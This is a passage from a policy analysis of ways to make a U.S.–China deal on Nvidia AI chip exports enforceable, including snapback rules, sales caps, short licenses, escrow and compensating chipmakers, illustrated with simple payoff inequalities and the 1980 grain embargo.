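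But waivers can become routine. A 1995 law required the United States to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem unless the president waived the requirement every six months, and presidents waived it from 1999 to 2017. Congress can also let the president lift a restriction more permanently. The U.S. Code lets him end the ban on Russian energy imports 90 days after certifying that Russia has met certain conditions, unless Congress enacts a disapproval, which he could veto.

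### Capping sales

Rules about defaults leave chipmakers' profits untouched. A sales cap would limit P, the profits at risk in a snapback. If the cap holds profits to K, the government reimposes controls only if:

S > wK + D

Compensation would instead shift part of the loss from chipmakers to taxpayers. If the government pays the companies C, they lose P − C and the public pays C. The condition becomes:

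S > w(P − C) + C + D

Full compensation reduces the right-hand side to P + D. It removes the extra weight that lobbying gives to profits, but the country still loses the profits.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the security benefit S is 10 and the other costs D are 3. It shows the right-hand side of the inequality and whether the government acts.

| Profits without a cap (P) | Weight on industry (w) | No new rule | Profits capped at 3 | Full compensation |
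|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7, yes | 6, yes | 7, yes |
| 9 | 1 | 12, no | 6, yes | 12, no |
| 4 | 2 | 11, no | 9, yes | 7, yes |
| 9 | 2 | 21, no | 9, yes | 12, no |

The cap works in every row of the table, while compensation works only when profits are modest. But the table overstates the cap's effectiveness, because cutting off a smaller flow of chips also brings a smaller security benefit. With w at 1, the cap still works if S falls from 10 to 7, but not if it falls to 5. Part of S is the benefit of showing that the United States keeps its word, which would not shrink with sales, so S might fall more slowly than profits. Even if the snapback failed, China would still receive fewer chips under the cap.

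A cap also gives China less reason to cooperate. In the earlier example, access to chips was worth 6 to China and cooperating reduced that by 2, so a one-in-three chance of a snapback was enough to deter China from breaking the deal. If a cap halved the value of access to 3, cooperating would leave China with 1, and the chance of a snapback would have to exceed two thirds. If the cap reduced the value below 2, China would have no reason to cooperate.

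The volume limit in BIS's January 2026 rule does little to keep profits small. It could have allowed up to 2 million H200s, worth about $50 billion at $25,000 each. BIS could also raise the limit overnight, and chipmakers would have reason to ask for an increase each year. A cap in a statute would be harder to change.

### Short licenses and prepaid orders

BIS could grant licenses for three or four months instead of the usual four years. It could then end sales by letting licenses expire rather than revoking them, and chipmakers could not treat years of future sales as already approved. However, chipmakers would have several chances a year to lobby for renewal. BIS would also have to process many more applications with fewer staff, so licenses might lapse by accident. Renewal could also become routine, as it did with Huawei's temporary license, which BIS first granted for only 90 days.

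Contracts could also make the Chinese buyer bear the cost of a cutoff. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance for H200s, with no refunds or cancellations. A source quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say* said the terms were strict because it was unclear whether Beijing would allow the shipments. Nvidia denied the report, saying it "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive," according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026).

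Suppose a buyer had prepaid $2.7 billion for 100,000 H200s when a snapback stopped the shipment. If Nvidia could keep the money and sell the chips elsewhere, it would gain from the cutoff. But it would still lose future orders, and it might refund the money to protect the relationship. Chinese buyers would demand a discount for the risk of losing their prepayment, and Beijing could forbid them to sign such contracts.

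Congress could help by barring lawsuits over the canceled orders. Resolution 2231 urged countries to prevent Iran from making such claims. But a chip deal should not exempt existing orders from a snapback, because China could then place large orders just before breaking the deal.

Escrow would put money at risk without relying on Nvidia to enforce a harsh contract. Chinese buyers would place a deposit with a bank in a third country, and the bank would pay it to the chipmakers if China broke the deal. In the earlier example, if losing the deposit cost China 4, the chance of a snapback needed to deter China would fall from 33 percent to 20 percent. The deposit would also offset some of the chipmakers' losses.

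Holding back the chipmakers' own revenue until China had complied would be a mistake, because it would give the chipmakers a reason to deny a breach. An independent party would also have to decide when to release the deposit. Governments can bargain over money held abroad, as the United States did in 2023 when it let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange.

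### Paying companies for their losses

The United States compensated exporters when President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The government took over contracts that grain companies could no longer fulfill, paying the contract price minus the companies' expected profits. It resold the contracts for about $2.1 billion and lost about $475 million, according to Congress's auditing agency (GAO 1981). The government also bought grain and raised price supports to protect farmers.

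Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* puts total spending to compensate for the lost sales at about $2.2 billion in 1980. It quotes McCalla's view that the compensation probably left American farmers better off in the medium term. Farmers still opposed the embargo. Ronald Reagan campaigned against it and lifted it in April 1981, less than 16 months after it began. By then the Soviet Union had found most of the grain it needed elsewhere, so the embargo's supporters had little success to point to.

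Compensating chipmakers would cost less for a chip that Nvidia could sell to other customers, such as the H200, than for one like the H20. Congress could set aside revenue from the 25 percent tariff to fund the compensation. If sales were $20 billion a year, the tariff would raise $5 billion a year and chipmakers would earn roughly $10 billion after production costs. Two years of tariff revenue could therefore replace one year of their profits.

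The money would have to be available before a breach. Otherwise Congress would have to vote during a crisis to pay one of the world's richest companies, and it might refuse. But a guarantee would encourage chipmakers to expand in China, just as expecting flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. Covering unsold stock and canceled orders but not expected profits, as in 1980, would limit this incentive.

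### The cost of an automatic threat

Automatic rules can punish a country that has kept its promises. Suppose inspectors check China's compliance four times a year, and each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach. Over the 20 checks in a five-year deal, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33 percent. Requiring a second, independent check to confirm each finding would cut that chance to below 1 percent, but would give China more time to stockpile chips after a real breach.

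False alarms weaken deterrence as well as trust. Let *r* be the chance that the United States restores controls even if China complies. In the earlier example, cooperating is then worth 6(1 − *r*) − 2, while breaking the deal is worth 6(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of a snapback after a breach. China cooperates only if:

*q* − *r* > 1/3

If the chance that controls return after a breach (*q*) is 60 percent and the chance that they return even though China has complied (*r*) is 10 percent, the difference is 50 points and China keeps the deal. If *r* rises to 33 percent, the difference falls to 27 points and China breaks the deal. A rule that makes controls return more often after a breach is therefore useful only if they still return much less often when China has complied.

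China already has reason to expect a high *r*. Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Washington has also tightened chip controls for many reasons unrelated to a Chinese breach. A law that made it even easier to restore those controls could speed up China's shift to Huawei.

Automatic rules can also leave less room to negotiate. Resolution 2231 allowed 30 days for talks and let the complaining country withdraw its notification if the two sides settled the problem. But if they did not, it restored all the old UN sanctions at once, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat even a partial return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend an agreement with the inspectors. A chip deal could instead stop new licenses first, then halt shipments under existing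 ones if China did not correct the breach.

A president might sometimes benefit from having less room to negotiate. In 2018 Xi could ask Trump to lift the export ban on ZTE because Trump had the power to do it. If only Congress could have lifted the ban, Xi's request would have achieved less. The threat of such bans would have been more credible, but Trump would have found it harder to trade relief for something valuable.

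To reassure China, the United States could promise to restore controls only after specified breaches. The president would still have broad authority under the Export Control Reform Act to impose them for other reasons. Congress could limit that authority while the deal lasted, but it would give up the power to respond to dangers the negotiators had not foreseen.
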